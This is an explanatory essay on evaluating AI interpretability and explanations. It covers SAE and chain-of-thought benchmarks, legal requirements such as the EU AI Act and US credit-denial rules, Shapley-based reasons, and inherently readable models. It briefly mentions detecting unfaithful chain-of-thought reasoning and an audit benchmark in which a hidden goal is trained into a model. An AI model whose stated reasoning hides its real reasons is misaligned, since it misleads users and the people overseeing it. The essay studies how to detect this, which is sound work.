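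SAEBench, which Adam Karvonen and colleagues released in 2025, compares SAEs on eight measures, including how well they separate concepts and help remove unwanted knowledge. The team tested more than 200 SAEs and found that those scoring better on standard measures such as reconstruction were not reliably more useful. Korznikov and colleagues later used SAEBench to test how well a few features predict concepts, so a SAEBench score now means little without a partly random baseline for comparison.

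AxBench, also from 2025, compares SAEs with much simpler methods at detecting a concept in text and at steering a model towards it. SAEs were not competitive at either task. Asking for the concept in the prompt steered Gemma-2 models best. For detection, one of the best methods was to subtract the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it.

*FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses whether a particular chain of thought is faithful, a question users often face. Experts labelled more than 1,000 chains of thought from four language models, judged over 300 of them unfaithful and marked the steps at fault. The team then tested eleven detection methods and found unfaithfulness harder to detect in more advanced models and in subjects that require a lot of knowledge. If about 30 per cent of the examples are unfaithful, a detector that calls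 everything faithful is right about 70 per cent of the time, so accuracy alone would be a poor measure. The labels are also a weaker ground truth than a planted mechanism, because experts can spot a contradiction or a skipped step but may accept a smooth account that leaves out the real reason.

For image models, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, built pairs of pictures that differ in one respect. In one set, an image generator changes an attribute of a bird, such as a plain breast to a spotted one. In the other, it removes an object from a scene. The researchers first match SAE features to attributes that people have labelled, then check whether the matched features respond to the edit:

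TAPAScore = Δ_add − Δ_rem

Δ_add is the average change in whether the features for the new attribute are active, and Δ_rem is the same average for the removed attribute. Suppose the "spotted" features switch on in 60 of 100 pairs and off in 5, and the "plain" features switch off in 40 and on in 10. Then Δ_add is 0.55, Δ_rem is −0.30 and the score is 0.85 out of a possible 2.

Klotz and colleagues also tested whether the scores separate trained SAEs from untrained ones, using SAEs for two image-recognition networks, CLIP and DINOv2. TAPAScore fell to nearly zero for an untrained SAE, and the score for matching features with labels also fell clearly. Three existing measures did not reliably separate the two, and one of them rated the untrained SAE higher. Larger dictionaries often matched the labels better but responded less well to the edits, so the researchers recommend moderate sizes. A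 good TAPAScore shows that a feature responds to spots, but not that CLIP uses the feature, because the experiment changes only the picture and never the activation directly.

### Judging methods by practical use

Researchers at Google DeepMind propose avoiding much of this difficulty by judging interpretability on practical tasks. In March 2025 a team there reported that classifiers built on SAE features were worse than ordinary linear probes at detecting harmful intent in prompts, and it gave SAE research a lower priority. That December, Neel Nanda and colleagues made the general case in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, advising researchers to start from a real problem, find a measurable task that stands in for it, try the simplest methods first, and use a complicated method only if it does better.

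This approach is valuable because it needs no ground truth about the mechanism. It also exposes methods that seem good mainly because of attractive examples, as AxBench did for steering.

A useful explanation may still be false. Partly random SAEs edited facts as well as trained ones did, so success at editing can't show that an SAE has found the model's own features. Mayne and colleagues found that explanations taken from another model family kept about nine-tenths of their value for predicting a model's answers. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that a practical benchmark, like any other, can produce false findings if it lacks a null model.

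How much this matters depends on what the user needs. A company that wants to block harmful prompts needs a detector with few errors, and can reasonably ignore how the detector relates to the model's reasoning. Someone who has to explain why the model refused a particular customer needs to know that relationship, because a detector that is right 99 per cent of the time may have nothing to do with that refusal. The two approaches are more alike when a false explanation would fail the practical task, such as finding a hidden goal or predicting the effect of an untried intervention. Those tasks are harder to build, and for now most require researchers to plant something in the model.

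### What the benchmarks cover

None of these benchmarks covers more than one of the three kinds of model. The only image benchmark uses networks that recognise pictures, not generators such as DALL·E, and no benchmark includes a protein-structure model. A score for an explanation of AlphaFold therefore can't be compared with one for GPT-4. The randomised-weight check could work for all three kinds because it needs only the model's weights, not labels. For example, researchers could train PairSAE on a copy of Boltz-2 with random weights and count how many biological concepts it still matched.

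| Benchmark | Language | Image | Protein | What it tests | Source of ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr | Small models | No | No | Circuit-finding methods | Program compiled into the weights |
| InterpBench | Small models | No | No | Circuit-finding methods | Circuit trained into the network |
| MIB, circuits | Yes | No | No | Circuit-finding methods | Behaviour under intervention, plus one planted circuit |
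| MIB, concepts | Yes | No | No | Methods for locating a concept | Expected answer after a swap |
| Causal Diagnosticity | Yes | No | No | Scores for written explanations | Facts edited by the researchers |
| Hidden-goal audit | Yes | No | No | Teams using several methods | Goal trained into the model |
| SAEBench | Yes | No | No | SAEs | Labelled text and interventions; mechanism unknown |
| AxBench | Yes | No | No | Concept detection and steering | Artificial texts with known concepts, and a model as judge |
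| FaithCoT-Bench | Yes | No | No | Detectors of unfaithful reasoning | Expert labels |
| Klotz and colleagues' image pairs | No | Recognition only | No | SAEs and scores for them | Human labels and edited pictures |

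## What standards and laws require, and what to report

The main technical standards and the laws in force in the United States and the European Union call for explanations that are accurate, understandable or both. They set no numerical test of faithfulness, so they do not supply the agreed measure that researchers lack.

### Technical standards

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) came closest to defining faithfulness in its 2021 report IR 8312, which sets out four principles for explainable AI. Systems should give reasons for their outputs, in a form their users can understand, and should operate only within the limits of their design. The remaining principle, "explanation accuracy", requires an explanation to correctly reflect why the system produced the output. NIST distinguishes this from the accuracy of the decision, since a wrong diagnosis can have an accurate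 explanation. The report contains no formula or minimum score, and following it is voluntary.

ISO/IEC TS 6254:2025 is a technical specification, a type of document that the international standards bodies publish when a subject is still developing. It describes methods for explaining AI systems and gives guidance on which ones suit the aims of different groups, such as policymakers, companies and users. It does not set a score that the resulting explanation must reach.

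In 2024, the engineering association IEEE published IEEE 2894, a guide to the architecture of explainable AI. Its earlier standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, IEEE 7001-2021, does have measurable levels, from 0 to 5 for each group of people it covers. For users, a higher level might require a robot to answer when someone asks why it just did something. An inspector can check that the robot has this function without finding out whether its answers are true.

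### European Union law

Most duties in the EU's AI Act concern "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 13 requires providers to make these systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output. Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk system's role in a decision that significantly affects them, and of the decision's main elements. A lender might satisfy part of Article 86 by saying that a loan officer relied on the system's score, without explaining how the model calculated it.

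Chung, Chung and colleagues complained in *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) that the Act had no tangible thresholds for transparency. They were quoting the European Commission's 2021 proposal, which lacked the right in Article 86, but the final Act has no such thresholds either.

The EU has postponed the start of the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 13 therefore does not bind anyone yet. The start date of Article 86 is less clear. It is in a different chapter, with the general start date of August 2026, but it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems are also postponed.

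Some other duties already apply. Chatbot providers must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, and developers of general-purpose models must document them and summarise their training data. None of these duties requires explaining a particular output. A European standard on logging, transparency and human oversight, prEN 18229-1, was still a draft when the EU agreed the postponement, and the lack of finished standards was a main reason for the delay. Following such a standard creates a legal presumption of compliance only once the Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal.

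For now, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is more useful to someone in the EU who wants an explanation, because it entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Chung and colleagues describe a long dispute over whether this amounts to a right to an explanation. The EU's Court of Justice largely settled it in February 2025, in the case of an Austrian customer whom a mobile phone company had refused after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be. Anyone who can run the model can test that kind of explanation.

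### US notices of credit denial

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit, under rules more detailed than the EU's. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires the statement of reasons to be "specific" and to indicate the "principal reason(s)". A lender can't simply tell applicants that they failed to reach the qualifying score.

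The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) requires in its official interpretation of the regulation, *Comment for 1002.9*, that the reasons "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender may not leave out a principal reason. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason. The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons but considers more than four unlikely to help. If an applicant passes an automated score and then fails a loan officer's review, the reasons must come from the review.

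The interpretation gives two examples of how to choose reasons from a credit score. A lender may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants. In either case, the reasons are the factors with the largest shortfalls. These invented figures show that the two methods can disagree:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, just passed | Shortfall | Average, all applicants | Shortfall |
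|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 30 | 40 | 10 | 55 | **25** |
| Length of credit history | 10 | 25 | **15** | 28 | 18 |
| Recent credit inquiries | 15 | 20 | 5 | 22 | 7 |

The main reason is length of credit history under the first method and payment history under the second. Lenders may use any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of either example method. This is the closest the rules come to a test of an explanation method, but the CFPB does not define how similar the results must be. Both example methods also assume that each factor has its own points. A traditional scorecard works this way, but a neural network may combine the factors in ways that leave no separate score for each.

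#### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In 2022 the CFPB issued a circular confirming that lenders who use complex algorithms must still give accurate reasons, and it issued another in 2023. It withdrew both in May 2025, along with other guidance. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* notes that the withdrawal was not necessarily final. According to the National Consumer Law Center's summary, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), the CFPB did not question the content of any of the documents. The duty to give accurate reasons comes from the statute and Regulation B, as Shanklin and colleagues point out, so withdrawing the circulars did not remove it.

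The CFPB then amended Regulation B in April 2026. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* page, the rule removed the "effects test", under which a neutral policy could count as discrimination because of its results. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. The CFPB still lists adverse action notices among the subjects the regulation covers. GAO's report to Congress, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), gives the rule's effective date as 21 July. In October, two organisations sued over the three changes, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026).

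Even without the effects test, accurate notices still matter for detecting deliberate discrimination. Congress expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to explain themselves. If a lender could give an innocuous reason for a refusal based on race, the notice would not deter discrimination.

### Choosing the reasons: the Wells Fargo procedure

Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to choose the reasons for refusing credit when the model is complex, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) compares the refused applicant with a reference applicant whom the model would approve. The method calculates the difference between the two applicants' log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the predicted probability of default. It then divides that difference among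 the factors using Baseline Shapley (B-Shap), which calculates Shapley values with the reference applicant as the baseline.

They demonstrated the method on simulated records of 50,000 customers. The model was a neural network that refused anyone whose probability of default was above 25 per cent. It used ten inputs, several of which measured nearly the same thing, so the researchers combined them into five groups:

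| Group of inputs | First applicant (29.4% risk) | Second applicant (85.8% risk) |
|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 1.925 | 1.785 |
| Credit inquiries | 1.173 | 0 |
| Balances | 0.126 | −0.328 |
| Use of available credit | 0.018 | −0.018 |
| Overdue accounts | 0 | 4.476 |

The first applicant's main reasons are a short credit history and too many inquiries. For the second, they are overdue accounts and a short credit history.

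Grouping the inputs affects which reasons appear in a notice. When the researchers scored all ten inputs separately, the second applicant's two largest contributions were 1.850 for the number of accounts at least 30 days overdue and 1.712 for the total amount overdue. A notice with two reasons would have mentioned late payment twice and left out credit history. But grouping can also make a reason too vague. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) gives the example of a group for revolving credit, such as credit cards. A large contribution from this group could come from a high balance, a low limit or the share of the limit in use. The law requires specific reasons, but the Shapley calculation can't determine which of these to name.

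Lenders also can't generally find a group's value by adding up the values of its inputs. The first applicant's two inquiry inputs have separate values of 1.010 and 0.186, which add up to 1.196, while the group's value is 1.173. The difference is small here, but a lender should calculate each group's value directly.

Nair and colleagues also recommend constraining the model itself so that, for example, more missed payments can never improve a score. This constraint avoids some absurd reasons without making the explanation less faithful. Their constrained network ranked new customers by risk slightly better than an unconstrained one (AUC 0.797 against 0.787).

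#### Whom to compare the applicant with

The choice of reference applicant strongly affects what the notice explains. In the demonstration, the reference applicant had the 75th-percentile value of every input and a default risk of only 1.6 per cent. The first applicant's log-odds were −0.876, the reference applicant's were −4.117, and the threshold for approval was about −1.099. The procedure explained a difference of 3.241, although the applicant had missed approval by only 0.223. About 93 per cent of the difference lay between the approval threshold and the reference applicant.

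Shanklin and colleagues argue that the legal setting supports a reference close to the approval threshold, because a notice should explain why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving them, and help the applicant see where they fell short. The CFPB's first example also compares applicants with people who only just passed. This is a good argument from the purpose of the notice, but a nearby reference is not compulsory, because the CFPB also accepts a comparison with all applicants. Nair and colleagues' procedure allows a reference on the threshold, though they warn that the threshold is an estimate and that each applicant would have a different reference.

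#### How to treat factors that act together

The law is less helpful when factors interact. Shanklin and colleagues describe an applicant with four problems. A short credit history and high use of credit raise the log-odds by 4, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 and inquiries add 2.5, whatever else is present.

| Factor | B-Shap value | Fall in log-odds if corrected alone |
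|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High use of credit | 2 | 4 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

B-Shap splits the joint effect of 4 equally, so a notice with two reasons would list missed payments and inquiries, even though correcting either of the other two factors would help the applicant more. If the credit bureau had recorded the applicant's use of credit wrongly, the notice would not show the applicant that this entry was worth checking.

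Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone has the same weakness as leave-one-out removal. If the model adds a penalty when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so neither would appear in the notice. The rules require the principal reasons but do not specify how to rank factors that share an effect. A lender that uses B-Shap should therefore explain why shares of the total are the right basis for a notice, and check whether correcting a factor it left out would have changed the decision.

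It would not help to test the procedure with a score based on the same assumptions. Shanklin and colleagues show that choosing the *k* factors with the largest B-Shap values is equivalent to choosing the notice *N* with the highest value of

corr( *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* with *D* replaced), |*N* ∩ *D*| / *k* )

Here *s* is the log-odds, *D* is a group of factors set to the reference applicant's values, and |*N* ∩ *D*| is the number of factors in that group that the notice names. The correlation gives the groups the same weights as Kernel SHAP. A bank that used it would always find that B-Shap had chosen the best possible notice of that length, so the correlation is not an independent measure of faithfulness, though it looks like one.

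### What to report without an agreed metric

In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed a ten-item reporting checklist for studies that use attributions. They argue that every attribution depends on assumptions, and that researchers should publish those assumptions with the result. The assumptions concern what it means for an input to be absent, which reference to use, what path to follow from the reference to the input, which alterations count as nearby, and what quantity the method preserves as it passes credit back through the network.

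Reports on circuits and written explanations need to disclose similar information. The table below lists eight things to report for any kind of explanation. The example is an invented report on the three-word complaint classifier, with "refund" and "reimbursement" as the redundant words A and B.

| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Name, version, settings and random seeds | Complaint classifier 2.1; no randomness |
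| Output | The exact number or property explained | Probability of "complaint" for one text: 0.90 |
| Claim | What must be true of the model if the explanation is right | The score depends on "refund" and "reimbursement" together |
| Baseline | What stands for an absent part | Deleted words; repeated with neutral words in their place |
| Alterations | Every change tested, including those with no effect | Each word removed alone, then both, in this text; both removed in 40 other texts |
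| Scores and spread | Scores chosen in advance, and how much they vary | Comprehensiveness: 0.60 with deletion, 0.54 with neutral words; median of 0.52 in the other texts, middle half 0.31 to 0.61. Sufficiency: 0.20 |
| Null model | The same procedure on a model with nothing learned | Highest comprehensiveness in 20 copies with random weights: 0.04 |
| Failures | Cases that contradict the claim | In 6 of the 40 other texts, removing both words lowered the score by less than 0.10 |

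The claim matters because removing either word alone lowers the score by just 0.05, while a reader who saw only the score of 0.60 might assume that each word was important by itself. The failures show that the explanation does not apply to every text containing both words, so anyone using it for another complaint should repeat the test.

Reports on some kinds of model need extra details. For a generated image, the report should include the random seed and the rule for deciding whether the image has the property in question. For a protein prediction, it should include the alignment of related sequences, since changing a residue without changing the alignment can give a misleading result. For a chatbot, it should include the full prompt, the date and the number of repeated runs. A lender should report the reference applicant, the groups of inputs and the rule for dividing joint effects.

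### Whether to adopt a single standard

A common test would make results comparable. Two suppliers can now both report high faithfulness using different scores or baselines, so a regulator can't easily tell which explanation is better. Chung and colleagues warn that companies under legal and economic pressure may adopt methods that do not meaningfully explain a decision. They argue that without detailed rules that define and evaluate standards, ad hoc methods could undermine a right to an explanation. They found that one company advertised "in-depth explainability" for image models, but its software documentation showed that the method was LIME, and the company did not make LIME's limitations clear. They also cite a fraud-detection study in which explanations, including those from LIME and SHAP, substantially reduced human analysts' accuracy.

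The same paper warns that explanation rules could become a "box-ticking" exercise, with legal thresholds replacing scientific standards. For example, if a regulator required the complaint classifier's explanations to score at least 0.50 for comprehensiveness, no single word would pass, because the best one scores 0.20. The pair "refund" and "reimbursement" would pass with 0.60, but naming all three words would score 0.80, the highest possible. Suppliers would have an incentive to name as much of the input as they could, which would make their explanations less useful. A limit on length, like the CFPB's advice about four reasons, would reduce this problem but would not show that comprehensiveness was the right score.

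Chung and colleagues are right about both dangers, and regulators can address much of the first without setting a minimum score for all explanations. They could now require a common reporting form that includes failed cases and the exact formula for each score, and a particular test wherever an explanation makes a clear claim. For example, if a lender tells an applicant that a lower balance would have led to approval, the regulator can require the lender to run the model with that balance. A minimum score would be premature while researchers are still finding that random attributions and blurred maps can beat real methods on established tests.

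## What to do when no explanation can be verified

A lender can check a claim about a lower balance by running its own model. Many people have no similar way to check an explanation. For example, nobody outside OpenAI can rerun a GPT-4 answer from 2024. Even explanations that people can test often fail. People can then either replace the opaque model with one they can read, or keep it and rely on its test record without an explanation.

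### Rudin's argument for readable models

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018; journal version 2019) makes the best-known case for replacing the model in decisions such as bail, parole and medical diagnosis. Like Afroogh and colleagues, Rudin argues that a separate explanation can't match an opaque model in every case. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90 per cent of cases is wrong in the other 10 per cent, and the user can't tell which those are.

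An explanation can also match the model's predictions and still be false. COMPAS is a proprietary score that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data. If so, a model that uses race could approximate COMPAS scores without describing how COMPAS calculates them.

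Rudin's alternative is a model short enough to read in full:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

An algorithm called CORELS found these rules in data from Broward County, Florida, by minimising

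(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if it corrects at least 1 per cent of the cases. On the same county's data, the list has error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which needs more than 130 factors. The short list also leaves less room for clerical mistakes. If staff enter each of 130 factors wrongly 1 per cent of the time, about 73 per cent of the forms (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) will contain an error.

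Rudin argues that readable models need not be less accurate on data that comes in tables with meaningful columns, though many people assume they must be. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent. The team gained more from reading the models, which exposed mistakes in the data that the team could then correct. Wells Fargo's constrained credit network also supports Rudin's view, since it slightly outperformed the unconstrained one.

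The argument is strong for credit and bail but much weaker for the systems that most need explaining. Nobody has found a short list of rules that can write an essay or predict how a protein folds. Rudin accepts that interpretability is harder to define for images, and that readable models can take more expertise and computation to build.

Making a model readable also doesn't establish that what it does is acceptable. Anyone can see that the first rule above treats young men differently from young women, and can object to it. Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI* gives the example of a simple algorithm that assigned exam grades in England partly on schools' past results. Students protested once they understood it, because it favoured rich schools. Readability doesn't settle which reasons to put in a notice either, because the CFPB's two methods can pick different main reasons from the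 same scorecard, even though every point on it is visible.

Rudin suggests banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions wherever a readable model performs as well. A weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. The weaker rule is easier to defend because it would produce the evidence needed to decide whether a ban was justified.

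### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck makes part of a neural network readable. The network first predicts concepts that people have named, then uses those predictions to produce its answer. A bird classifier might predict "spotted breast" and "hooked bill" before it names the species. A user can read the concepts, correct one and see whether the answer changes.

However, the network can pass on more than the concept's name suggests. Suppose the "spotted breast" unit gives 0.9 for thrushes and 0.8 for starlings. Both values mean "yes", but the next layer can use the difference to tell the species apart. Researchers call this leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines one form of it as

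I(*Ĉ*ᵢ; *Y*) > I(*C*ᵢ; *Y*)

Here *I* measures how much information one quantity contains about another, *C*ᵢ is the true concept, *Ĉ*ᵢ is the network's version of it, and *Y* is the answer.

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace leakage to the usual training objective. It rewards each unit for predicting its concept but does not stop the unit from carrying other information, in the worst case the entire input. A user who changes the "spotted breast" unit may therefore change something else as well. To prevent this, they train a small network to predict each unit's value from the true concept alone, and penalise the gap between the predicted and actual values. Another remedy is to have each unit pass on only a yes or a no.

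### Steerling-8B

The company Guide Labs has built a concept bottleneck into a language model with 8 billion parameters. It announced the base model in February 2026, in *Steerling-8B*. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how it works. The model starts with a block of 64 masked tokens and fills them in. For each token, a Transformer produces a list of numbers *h*, as in other language models. A concept module then divides *h* into three parts:

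*h* = *k̂* + *û* + ε

The first part, *k̂*, is a weighted sum of directions for 33,732 labelled concepts. The second, *û*, is a weighted sum of directions for about three times as many concepts that the model learned without labels. The residual, ε, is whatever remains. The last step of the model is linear, so the score of a possible token *y* divides in the same way:

score(*y*) = *k̂*·*W*_y + *û*·*W*_y + ε·*W*_y

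*W*_y is the list of weights for that token. If "Mediterranean cuisine" has an activation of 0.5, and the product of its direction with the weights for "olive" is 4, the concept adds exactly 2 to the score of "olive". In the finished model, at most 32 labelled and 128 unlabelled concepts are active for each token.

#### Agreement and validity

Madsen and colleagues call an attribution faithful if it meets two conditions. The first, agreement, is that the attribution predicts the effect of an intervention to within a stated tolerance ξ:

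|actual change − predicted change| ≤ ξ

The second, validity, requires the intervention to put the model in a state its training prepared it for. Infidelity scores already test something like agreement, but validity adds a safeguard against the unfamiliar inputs that distort many removal-based tests. Steerling-8B's training included masked tokens throughout, so the model learned a way to represent a missing word.

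For the labelled concepts, agreement holds by design, so subtracting "Mediterranean cuisine" from the final sum lowers the score of "olive" by exactly 2. The attributions to words in the prompt have no such guarantee. Madsen and colleagues define a word's importance as the effect of masking it, but they calculate it with integrated gradients. Those two methods gave 0.05 and 0.30 for the same word in the three-word classifier. Integrated gradients also evaluates the model on blends of a word and a mask, but the model was trained only on whole words and whole masks.

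#### What remains unexplained

The residual is by definition whatever the concepts leave out, so the three parts would add up exactly even if the concepts were meaningless. The training discourages the model from relying on the residual but doesn't eliminate it. In a small experiment, removing the residual lowered accuracy on a common-sense test from about 36 to 31 per cent, so the team kept it.

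The team reports that concepts account for 88 per cent of the base model's output scores and 89 per cent of the chat version's. These figures combine labelled and unlabelled concepts, so they don't show how much each group contributes. They also don't explain why a concept became active, because an ordinary Transformer computes the activations. Madsen and colleagues accept that their guarantee covers particular questions about the model and not every component.

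The labels come from other models. One language model tagged 44 million passages, software grouped the tags into clusters, and the language model named the clusters. A smaller model then applied the labels to the training text. In a check on 100 concepts, people saw only the words most characteristic of each. They recognised a clear concept in 55 per cent of responses and judged the words incoherent in 17 per cent. In a second check on 34 concepts, people rated the machine's labels at 3.98 out of 5 and labels written by other people at 3.50. The machine's labels are therefore reasonable on the whole, but leakage is still possible. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" unit that also carries information about gender. The calculation of the unit's effect would be correct, but someone reading the label would not know that gender was involved.

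Guide Labs also chose the four measures of interpretability, and three of them track goals it trained the model to meet. One of the three, the overlap between labelled and unlabelled concepts, worsened from 1.546 to 2.863 in the chat version. The fourth uses a language model to judge whether each concept's direction favours words that fit its label. A useful outside check would be to train a small copy of the model with the labels shuffled among the passages and see how far the scores fall.

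#### The cost in capability

The concept module accounts for only 4 per cent of the parameters. In smaller models, which the team trained with and without it, the module reduced performance slightly, and the reduction did not grow with scale. The base model averaged 51.6 per cent on seven benchmarks, within about 10 per cent of the average for six open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. It scored higher than Llama 2 7B, which averaged 48.2, but almost 16 points lower than OLMo 2 7B. The chat version did worse against its peers, averaging 33.6 per cent on six tests, compared with 55.4 for Llama 3 8B. These peers are small, older models. Steerling-8B shows that a language model can have a partly readable last step with little loss of performance, but it is not good enough to replace a leading chatbot.

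### Transformers with mostly zero weights

OpenAI has tried to make the whole computation readable, not just its last step. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. The sparsest models kept about one weight in 1,000. Each neuron then has few connections, which discourages the network from spreading a concept over many units.

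Circuits for 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, were about 16 times smaller in the sparse models than in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. The circuit for quotation marks has just 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening mark, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the string.

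Gao and colleagues used another circuit to predict a mistake before anyone had seen it, a demanding test that few explanations of a language model have passed. To decide whether a list is nested inside another, the model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. The average for two brackets would be 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.02 over 100. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would mistake long nested lists for flat ones, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

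*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained one at a time, far more than in ordinary models. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues expect that they will probably never match leading models. A researcher needed about a day to interpret each of three circuits, which the team had chosen because they looked simple. The method is valuable for research, but nobody can yet use it to build a competitive chatbot.

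### Relying on tested performance

Most people who use AlphaFold don't know why it predicted a particular structure, but its record gives them good grounds for using it anyway. AlphaFold 2 won the field's main prediction contest in 2020 and has since predicted more than 200 million structures, and comparisons with data indicate that a high fraction of them are highly accurate (Beisbart 2026, *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*). Beisbart considers it fair to say that this record justifies believing that AlphaFold's next prediction will be true or an excellent approximation.

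Philosophers call the underlying view reliabilism, which holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer knows how the process works. For example, doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain. Performance tests also directly measure what the user cares about, while explanations do not. An unverified explanation may even do harm, as in the fraud study, where explanations made human analysts less accurate.

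The argument depends on the next case resembling the test cases. A network that identifies fish by anglers' fingers will do well on photographs from anglers and badly on photographs from an aquarium. Rudin describes a medical network that had learned to use the word "portable" in x-ray images, which indicated the type of equipment rather than the patient's condition. Its accuracy could fall in a hospital with different machines. AlphaFold 3's record on natural proteins is poor evidence of its accuracy on altered ones, since it often predicted that a molecule would stay in a binding site that had been altered and could no longer hold it. The relevant record is the model's accuracy on similar cases, but it can be hard to tell which cases are similar without knowing what the model relies on.

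Ordinary testing also reveals little about rare failures. Suppose a system passes *n* independent tests without an error. The highest failure rate *p* still compatible with that result, at the usual 95 per cent level, satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

A thousand tests without an error can't rule out a failure rate of 0.3 per cent. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about 3 million tests without an error. Even a low rate may mean many failures, since 0.1 per cent of 200 million structures is 200,000.

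Some decisions also require reasons, however reliable the system is. A borrower who is refused a loan may be legally entitled to reasons, and they cannot learn what counted against them from the fact that the model is right 95 per cent of the time.

### Choosing a course

Someone who has an output and no verified explanation can work through four questions:

1. **Is anyone owed reasons for the decision?** If so, use a readable model, or have a person decide on grounds they can state.
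2. **Can someone check the output itself before it does harm?** If so, check it. That is usually easier than verifying an explanation.
3. **If not, has the system passed enough tests on cases like this one?** If so, rely on it for those cases and keep counting its errors.
4. **Is the answer to all three questions no?** Then don't use the output for this purpose.

For credit decisions, a lender should start with a readable model, such as a scorecard or a short list of rules, because on tabular data these often perform as well as opaque models. A lender that prefers an opaque model should show how much accuracy it adds. If the lender can't verify the model's reasons for a refusal, a loan officer should review the application afresh and explain the resulting decision.

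No interpretable model is nearly as capable as a chatbot, so a chatbot user should usually ask whether the answer itself can be checked. The user can look up the sources, run the code or redo the calculation. The New York lawyers who asked ChatGPT whether its cases were real should have searched for them in a legal database. If nobody can check an answer in time, the user should rely on it only where tests on similar questions show an acceptable error rate. An employer who uses a chatbot to reject job applicants should ask whether an interpretable model could do the job instead.

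A user can normally check a generated image by looking at it. If the stop sign is red and should be white, they can generate another picture without knowing why the first was wrong. They can find out whether the generator favours men when asked for doctors by counting the results of many prompts, but not from a single picture. It is harder to establish whether a picture copies someone's work, because that may require searching the training images.

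For a protein structure, relying on tested performance is the better choice, provided the protein resembles those in the tests. The pLDDT score helps identify doubtful regions, though the score and the structure can both be wrong at once. A biologist can often use the prediction to plan an experiment that would expose a mistake. If the protein has an altered binding site, or switches between two folds as KaiB does, past test results offer much less support. The biologist should then measure the structure or the binding before relying on the prediction.
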